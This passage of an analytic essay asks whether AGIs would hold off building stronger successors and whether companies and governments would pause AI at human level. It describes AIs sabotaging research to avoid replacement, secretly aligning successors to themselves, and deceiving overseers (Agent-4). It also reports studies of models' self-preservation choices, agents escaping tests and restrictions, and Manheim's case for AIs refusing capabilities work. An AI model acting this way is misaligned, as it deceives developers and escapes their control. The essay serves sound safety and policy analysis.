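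Salib hopes that a plateau would give people a fair chance to solve alignment before the AIs did, since the problem would be about equally hard for both. But the AIs would have an advantage, because they could think faster and run in many copies. If they worked on how to align a successor with their own goals, there would be a period of human-level research, but it could end with a superintelligence loyal to the AIs. People would benefit from that research only if they could see the results and use them first. Salib acknowledges that millions of human-level AIs might amount to a superintelligence if they were free to coordinate.

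### Growing without a stranger

An AGI might not need a successor with unfamiliar goals, because it could run more copies of itself, which would start out with its own goals. Salib answers that those goals may refer to the AI itself. If an AI wants to bend as much metal as possible, and wants to do the bending itself, an exact copy is a competitor. He expects such goals to be common because training usually rewards an AI only for its own actions. But the AGI could limit the danger by setting each copy to delete itself after finishing one task.

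Faster chips would change an AI less than new training would. Salib considers running on faster chips a fairly safe kind of self-improvement, though he suspects that a mind running at a very high speed would develop different priorities. He also thinks people might notice an AI trying to build its own chip factory. But AI companies buy faster chips anyway, so an AGI could gain speed without doing anything unusual.

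An AGI that was willing to run faster and in more copies, but not to train a smarter successor, would be almost ideal for a period of human-level research. It would do a huge amount of research, and nobody would have to forbid it to build a smarter system.

Small upgrades are harder to classify. An AGI could add a little training at a time and check after each step that its goals had not changed. But an AI whose goals had changed would no longer want to undo the change. Having the unmodified version do the checking would be safer, but it might miss small changes that add up over many upgrades.

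### Is it easier for an AI to pass on its goals?

The third premise assumes that AIs would find alignment about as hard as people do. Salib argues that they would, because an AI's learned goals are spread across billions of parameters, where neither people nor the AI can read them.

But the AGI would have some advantages. It could experiment on copies of itself, which people cannot do. It could also write millions of examples of how it would act and train the successor to imitate them. Claude Sonnet 5 did something similar in Anthropic's August experiment. It wrote training data that improved a stronger model's behaviour, though it was not trying to pass on its own goals.

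An AI's goals might also be simpler than ours. People disagree about what they value and struggle to write it down, whereas an AI that wanted only to bend metal could check fairly easily whether its successor wanted the same. If simple goals are easier to pass on, an AI with alien goals like these would have less reason to wait before building a successor than one that cared about everything people care about.

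### AIs with nothing to protect

Many AIs may have no long-term goals. An AI that only wants to finish its current task has no reason to worry about what its successor will do next year. Another might want whatever its developer wants and build the next model because the developer asked. The reluctance argument doesn't apply to either kind of AI.

Differences between AIs also make a plateau less likely. If ninety-nine AGIs refuse to build a successor and one is willing, that one will build it. Similarly, a company with a reluctant model could train it further until it complied or give the job to a different model.

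### What models choose for their successors

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested what kind of successor today's models prefer. They gave five models a hypothetical case in which the model had built a far more capable successor and would soon retire. The model could train the successor as its own continuation, make it obey the old model over the human operator, or have it follow the operator. The models chose to have the successor follow the operator 96% of the time.

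Hao and Ho then trained new versions of each model on 1,200 short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to. Depending on the version, "I" meant the model's weights (its trained parameters), the process running at that moment, its family of models, its goal or its preferences. The dialogues contained no wishes or value judgements, but training on them changed the models' answers.

| What the model learned that it is | Successor follows the operator | Successor continues the model | Successor obeys the old model first |
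|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Its weights | 85% | 11% | 4% |
| Its running process | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Its model family | 43% | 48% | 8% |
| Its goal | 46% | 44% | 10% |
| Its preferences | 41% | 43% | 17% |

A successor can belong to the same family as its predecessor, or share its goal or preferences, but it cannot have the same weights or be the same running process. The models were much more likely to make the successor another version of themselves if they could see it that way.

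The same was true of copies. Hao and Ho asked models whether a maintainer should shut the model down and hand its work to an identical copy. Models without the extra training approved 47% of the time. Those trained to identify with their weights, family, goal or preferences approved 74% to 95% of the time, and those trained to identify with their running process approved 11% of the time. An AI's willingness to grow by copying itself may therefore depend on what it identifies with, which a small amount of training can change.

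Even the 96% figure depends on the question. In another case, the model was the last one with its preferences and could give its successor either the same preferences or different ones, with no option to follow the operator. Models without the extra training chose the same preferences 98% of the time. Those models may have been deferring to people in the first case while still preferring a successor like themselves when no one instructed them otherwise.

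The models answered multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations and did not train anything. Hao and Ho ran the extra training only once per version, so they could not tell how much the results would vary between runs. The experiment also leaves out the choice that matters most to Salib, whether to build a successor, because the successor already exists in the story.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a similar test question, in which a model chooses between giving its successor the developers' goals and giving it the model's own goals while hiding this from evaluators. The second option involves deception, so a model could reject it out of honesty and still prefer that its own values survive.

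### Reasons to go ahead anyway

An AGI that would like to wait before building a successor may be replaced before it can. Suppose a successor built today has a 30% chance of sharing the AGI's goals, and one built after two more years of alignment research has a 90% chance. Suppose also that each year there is a 50% chance that the developer will replace the AGI with a model that has other goals. The AGI then has only a 25% chance of lasting two years, so waiting gives it a 22.5% chance (0.25 × 0.9) of building a successor that shares its goals, compared with 30% if it builds one now. These numbers are invented, but AI companies do replace their best models every few months. An AGI could act by shaping a successor that its company had already ordered.

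Salib suggests instead that AIs threatened with replacement might protect themselves by sabotaging human research, for example by corrupting data or adding bugs to code. This would prolong the human-level period, but the AIs would be secretly undermining their developers.

A misaligned AGI might also risk building a successor whose goals it could not predict. If people would otherwise keep control, the AGI could prefer even a successor poorly aligned with it, provided it expected that successor to share more of its preferences than people do.

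### Two AGIs deciding whether to wait

Waiting is riskier for an AGI that has rivals. Suppose two AGIs, A and B, each decide whether to build a successor now or wait until they have solved alignment. Getting everything it wants is worth 10 to each of them. If both wait, they later compromise and get 8 each. A successor built now has a 30% chance of sharing its builder's goals, so if only one AGI builds, it expects 3 and the other gets nothing. If both build, each has a 15% chance of getting what it wants, so each expects 1.5. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

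| | B waits | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 8, 8 | 0, 3 |
| A builds | 3, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 |

If A expects B to wait, A should wait too, since waiting gives it 8 and building gives it 3. If A expects B to build, A should build, since building gives it 1.5 and waiting gives it 0. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Salib suggests that AI development may have this form. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building, whether or not the other builds.

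With these payoffs, A should wait if it thinks B is more than about 23% likely to wait. If alignment research raises the chance that a successor shares its builder's goals from 30% to 60%, A needs to be more than 60% sure that B will wait. If that research raises the chance above 80%, building alone is worth more than the 8 A gets when both wait, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Progress on alignment therefore makes waiting less stable unless the AGIs can check on each other or have a binding agreement to share the benefits.

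Salib thinks AIs could be better than people at coordinating to wait. They might show each other their code, though understanding it could be difficult. Copies of the same model could predict each other's choices, and at first there might be only a few AIs. Coordination gets harder as the number of AIs grows. If ten AGIs each have an independent 95% chance of waiting, the chance that all ten wait is only about 60%.

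There may also be little time to reach an agreement. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario, two companies trail the leader by only one month. If the leading AGI waited more than a month and its rivals did not, it would lose its lead.

Obedient AGIs could end up in the same race because of the people who give them orders. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* imagines many people with AGIs that follow instructions and can improve themselves. The first person to tell an AGI to hide, improve itself and take over would probably win, so the essay compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma played only once. It raises the concern that the least scrupulous person would move first. One reader objected that if moving first were so decisive, the first group with an AGI could also stop anyone else from building one. The author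 agreed that this was possible but thought that it could be bloody and that cautious people might wait too long to do it.

### Agent-4's shortcut

*AI 2027* describes a fictional AI that chooses to build a stronger successor. A company called OpenBrain has its best AI researcher, Agent-4, design the next model, Agent-5. OpenBrain wants Agent-5 to follow the company's written principles, but Agent-4 picked up different goals in training and plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4.

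Agent-4 faces Salib's problem, because its goals are a messy mixture that would be hard to pass on. It decides to build Agent-5 around a single aim, making the world safe for Agent-4, and to leave the details for later. In one of the story's two endings, OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down, while in the other Agent-4 builds its successor.

The story is an illustration, not evidence that a real AGI would behave this way. It does suggest a gap in the argument that AGIs would be reluctant to build stronger successors, since a successor might not need to share all of an AGI's goals if it would reliably protect the AGI. But giving a much smarter system even one simple aim is still an alignment problem, and the story assumes that Agent-4 can solve it.

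### An honest AGI that advises delay

An AGI could share its developers' aims and still conclude that they should not build anything stronger yet. In *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, Manheim argues that AIs should decline such work because people could stop but seem unlikely to. He hopes that near-future AIs will listen to reason even if people do not.

Whether an AGI would warn its developers against building a successor depends partly on its training. A company that rewards an AI for making models more capable may also teach it that current alignment methods are good enough. An AI that has learned to please people may tell an eager developer to go ahead. It would help if developers asked the AGI specific questions, such as how likely the successor is to be misaligned and which experiment would show it, instead of asking whether to proceed.

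The developer would then have to decide whether to believe the advice. On Salib's account, a misaligned AGI that wanted to protect itself would also recommend delay. One with a plan like Agent-4's would recommend going ahead, so neither recommendation shows whose interests the AGI is serving. People could still check its reasons, especially if it could point to an experiment in which a stronger model hid its intentions. Its advice would also be more credible if it were willing to be replaced by another model of the same ability.

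An AGI that refused to work would put more pressure on its developer than one that only advised delay, but it would also give the developer a reason to distrust it. Either way, it would be asking the developer to stop just as the technology became most profitable. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* points out that human-level AI would be so valuable that companies would be strongly tempted to keep going, and their lobbyists would fight any pause.

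## Would developers and governments hold AI at the human level for a time?

A company that stops making its AI more capable gives its rivals time to catch up. How long it can pause without losing its lead depends on how far ahead it is of its nearest rival. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calls such a pause "burning" a lead. It requires no new law or inspectors, and it ends automatically once a rival catches up. But Bostrom thinks that it is unclear which company leads at present and that the leader is only a few months ahead.

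### A four-month lead

Suppose company A builds an AGI four months before company B does, then immediately stops capability work and puts its AIs on alignment. If alignment research runs at five times today's pace, A can do 20 months' worth of it before B has an AGI too. A might prefer to spend only three months this way and keep the fourth as a margin.

The value of that margin depends on the feedback loop. A one-month lead amounts to one month of progress if AI keeps improving at the old pace, but to a year of progress at that pace if AGIs make progress 12 times as fast. The table shows A's lead on the day B builds its AGI, measured in progress at the old pace.

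| Months A spends on alignment | A's lead if progress stays at the old pace | A's lead if AGIs make progress 12× as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 months | 4 years |
| 2 | 2 months | 2 years |
| 3 | 1 month | 1 year |
| 4 | none | none |

A faster loop makes the same four calendar months yield far more capability, so they are harder to give up. Each month A spends on alignment now reduces its advantage over B by a year. If A spends none of the four months on alignment, it ends up four years ahead, which might decide the competition for good. Keeping such a lead also has dangers. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead into a decisive military advantage, and that rivals who expect this might threaten or attack first.

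The example assumes that B follows the same path four months later. But if B steals A's AGI, or rents it as a customer, and uses it for AI research, B can speed up at once. At 12 times the old pace, B would close the four-month gap in ten days. A also has to guess how far behind B is. If A's lead could be anything from two to six months, A can safely count on only two. Any part of the lead that A uses at human level is also unavailable later, when A might need it more because its system is more capable.

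### Amodei's extra year or two

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that developers must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. He hopes for "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*), which is more time than any one company's lead could provide.

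Two things had changed his mind. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and in July, OpenAI agents had broken out of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees. They check whether the company follows its own safety rules, during training as well as before release.
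2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Meanwhile, they restrict China's access to advanced chips and guard against the theft of models, so that slowing down does not let China overtake them.

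It makes sense for the evaluators to come first, because competing companies have the same problem as the two AGIs in the stag hunt, where each should wait only if it is confident that the other will. An evaluator inside a rival's offices could see whether a training run had really stopped. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised to admit evaluators, and Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed Amodei too, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

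In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei committed Anthropic to waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. He called this a small, experimental first step towards a speed limit. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He considers a case in which six more generations of Claude follow once AI is improving itself, where the waits would total 12 weeks.

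A fixed wait slows a fast loop more than a slow one. If each generation takes three months, a 14-day wait makes it about 15% longer, but if each takes two weeks, the same wait halves the pace. These are upper limits, since older models can continue capability research in the meantime. Anthropic would also have to decide whether a round of post-training counts as a new model. If it doesn't, repeated post-training could avoid most of the waiting. The rule would still allow the newest model to spend those 14 days on alignment.

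Amodei says stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland (2026) disagrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would resume the research, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

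### Plan A: ten years instead of none

Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, describes such a deal in detail in *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. It depicts Plan A, the course the group thinks governments should take, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Each government assumes the other will cheat if it can, so the plan starts with computer chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that only a few factories make advanced AI chips, and that inspectors could trace most existing ones through sales records or find them in huge data centres. Both countries would move their chips to sites the other can audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would cover 98.5% of the chips.

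New training runs then stop temporarily worldwide. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* suggests that inspectors would probably check that chips were only running existing models. After long negotiations, companies start training again under a joint ceiling on capability, which the two governments raise together. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when the AIs are about as capable as the most brilliant people. Billions of these AIs then work on alignment until it is safe to trust them with more, around 2040 in the scenario.

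Plan A would create a period of human-level research, with tens of billions of researcher-years spent on alignment. The AIs would not have to be fully aligned at the start. They would work in guarded data centres whose outside connections were so slow that copying an AI out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Astral Codex Ten concedes that these measures would not contain a superintelligence, which is why the limit on AI capability has to stay at human level.

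The pause in Plan A is meant to be temporary. Plan A estimates that a government with the missing 1.5% of chips would need somewhat more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion in secret. Treaties also break down (the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, according to Astral Codex Ten), and better chips and algorithms would eventually let small groups train dangerous AIs. These limits give the plan a decade or two.

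Plan A requires two rival governments to take superintelligence seriously, trust their inspectors and keep to a deal through several changes of leadership. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project presented it as a proposal, not a prediction, and its authors give it only a 5% to 20% chance.

### Capping progress per year

Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider a more modest measure, limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period. Suppose a government allowed only as much progress per calendar year as was typical before AGI. A company whose AGIs worked 12 times as fast would reach the limit in a month. For the other eleven months, it could use the same AGIs for alignment research, medicine or anything else except building stronger systems. Capability growth would then pause for most of each year, with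 the first pause near human level.

Someone would have to measure the progress, though. METR had far better access to Anthropic than most regulators have to any company, yet its estimates of the speed-up still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on which reasonable method was used to analyse the data. A company near its limit would have good reason to prefer the lower figure. Chan and colleagues want governments to start requiring standard reports on AI research now, because an intelligence explosion would move too fast for normal policymaking.

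A cap on companies' training is easier to verify than a cap on their research. A frontier training run uses a great many chips for months, while an agent working on alignment may look much like one working on capabilities. Plan A would address this by letting each country see the other's research. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that gives both countries time to make their systems safe without fearing that the other will race ahead. Sharing research would also show each country how to build better AI, so the plan works only if both accept giving up their secrets.

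### Where Bostrom would pause

Bostrom has worked out when a pause would be most useful. He considers only the interests of people alive today, for whom waiting has a cost: about 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. A successful superintelligence raises this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, then launching gives people longer lives on average as long as the chance *x* that it kills everyone satisfies

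(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. But developers can also wait while safety research lowers the risk. If the risk starts at *p* and falls at a continuous rate *s*, the best time to wait is

t = (1/s) × ln[p(m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence, 1/40, and *m*₁ is the rate with it, 1/1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, it is best to launch at once. These are its results for a few cases:

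| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

(A 10% fall is relative, so 50% would become 45%.) The longest waits come when safety research moves at a moderate speed, because very slow research makes waiting pointless and very fast research is soon finished. In this model, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by roughly two percentage points. A four-month pause would have to lower it by about 0.7 percentage points, which seems easy if the AIs are any good at alignment.

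When Bostrom would pause depends on the rate of safety research, which will probably change over time. Before AGI, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once an AGI exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore assumes very rapid safety progress for weeks to months, then fast progress for about a year. After that, progress drops to roughly its earlier rate for several years and then becomes very slow.

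In Bostrom's model, the best policy in a wide range of cases is to pause for a few months to a few years, starting when AGI first becomes possible and ending before anyone deploys it at full scale. His slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some cases, it is even best to reach AGI sooner in order to pause there.

Bostrom deliberately does not separate AGI from superintelligence. His pause is a human-level research period if the system is about as able as a human expert at that point. If the system is already far more able, the pause means confining a superintelligence while people study it, which is much more dangerous. The length of each phase is also an assumption. Lifland forecasts many years of necessary work, which does not fit a burst that is mostly over in months.

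The result also depends on whose interests count. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out the aim of minimising the risk to humanity's whole future. Bostrom's earlier work found that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower that risk, because the people who might live in the future far outnumber those alive now.

### What could go wrong with a pause

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. If it exempts national security, AI research may move from companies to secret military projects with less oversight. If chips and algorithms keep improving while nobody trains a larger model, progress after the pause could be much more sudden than it would have been without one. This last problem is serious for Plan A, because if the deal collapsed in the 2030s, both sides would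 have far more computing power than they have today.

A body that can stop AI research can also misuse that power. Chan and colleagues give the example of a government that slows every company except the one it favours. Bostrom worries that enforcement of an international ban could become oppressive, or that a short moratorium could become permanent because there is always a reason to wait a little longer. Neither problem arises when one company uses its lead to pause, but that pause lasts only until the next company catches up.

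Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and gives his own views in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, thinks that restrictions on using AI in AI research would be too blunt. In November 2026 he distinguished two kinds of recursion. In weak recursion, a technology helps people make more and better versions of it, as iron tools helped smiths make more iron. In strong recursion, a technology plans and builds its own successor without people. Ball wants laws everywhere to forbid companies from handing control of AI development to AI. But he sees almost no evidence of this happening, and reads METR's finding about Anthropic as a case of weak recursion.

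Ball points out that every frontier company's safety plan relies on AI to watch other AIs, strengthen security and do alignment research. A ban on AI-assisted research would also stop much of this work. Banning only the dangerous part would be hard, because research into how models work can make them both safer and more capable. Instead of a ban, he favours embedded evaluators, audits and public incident reports.

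Ball's argument is strong against a general ban but weaker against a speed limit. Even if people directed every step, a process running at 12 times the old pace would still reach superintelligence quickly. Ball himself expects that weak recursion could bring faster progress over the next year than ever before. He also insists that people must actually control AI development, not just in name. A law enforcing that would make companies wait until someone understood each step, which would slow them about as much as some of the limits he opposes.

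### What companies and governments did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. If leads are as short as those Bostrom describes, this exception could apply in most situations.

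Companies paused some of their training later in the year, mainly because of security problems. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI stopped training its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, for just over two weeks before releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, but The Indian Express still described that run as on hold in mid-September. Anthropic announced a pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, OpenAI stopped more of its work after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only when the company was confident in its additional safeguards.

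| Company | What it paused | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Part of the training of its newest models | A little over two weeks, in August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August by OpenAI's account; still on hold in mid-September according to The Indian Express |
| Anthropic | Training in its riskier environments | Several weeks, in summer |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | From September, with no end date |

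These pauses show that companies will stop valuable work for weeks when their own agents visibly misbehave. They are weaker evidence that a company would stop for months because of what the next model might do. If an AGI seemed well behaved, its developer would have no such reason to pause and would give up far more by waiting.

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has agreed to slow down. President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is not legally binding, and the Associated Press described it as a form of self-policing. In China, the state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. That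 reaction is not surprising, since Amodei's plan includes tighter limits on chip sales to China.

The US and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk. After a summit in September, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Reporting incidents is much easier than letting the other country's inspectors into data centres. In December, Lifland still described a slowdown deal as something the two countries had yet to negotiate.

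### One decision in AI 2027

*AI 2027* has two endings, which depend on whether a committee of executives and government officials decides to keep using an AI called Agent-4. In autumn 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned, but the evidence is not conclusive and a Chinese company is only about two months behind.

In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which carries out its plan for Agent-5. Superintelligence arrives within months, and the AIs eventually kill almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, and investigators catch it deceiving them and shut it down. OpenBrain goes back to weaker models whose reasoning people can read, and uses them to build safer successors. The government also gives OpenBrain the computing power of other American companies, which protects its lead during this work. OpenBrain still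 builds a superintelligence in 2028, but this one obeys people. A small group ends up with enormous power.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain gets a short period of human-level research only by returning to less capable AIs, because Agent-4 is already better at AI research than any person. If the committee had met a few months earlier, it could have kept the AIs it had then. Both endings begin with the same technology and the same two-month lead, so the committee's decision alone determines whether OpenBrain escalates immediately or spends a period on safer research.
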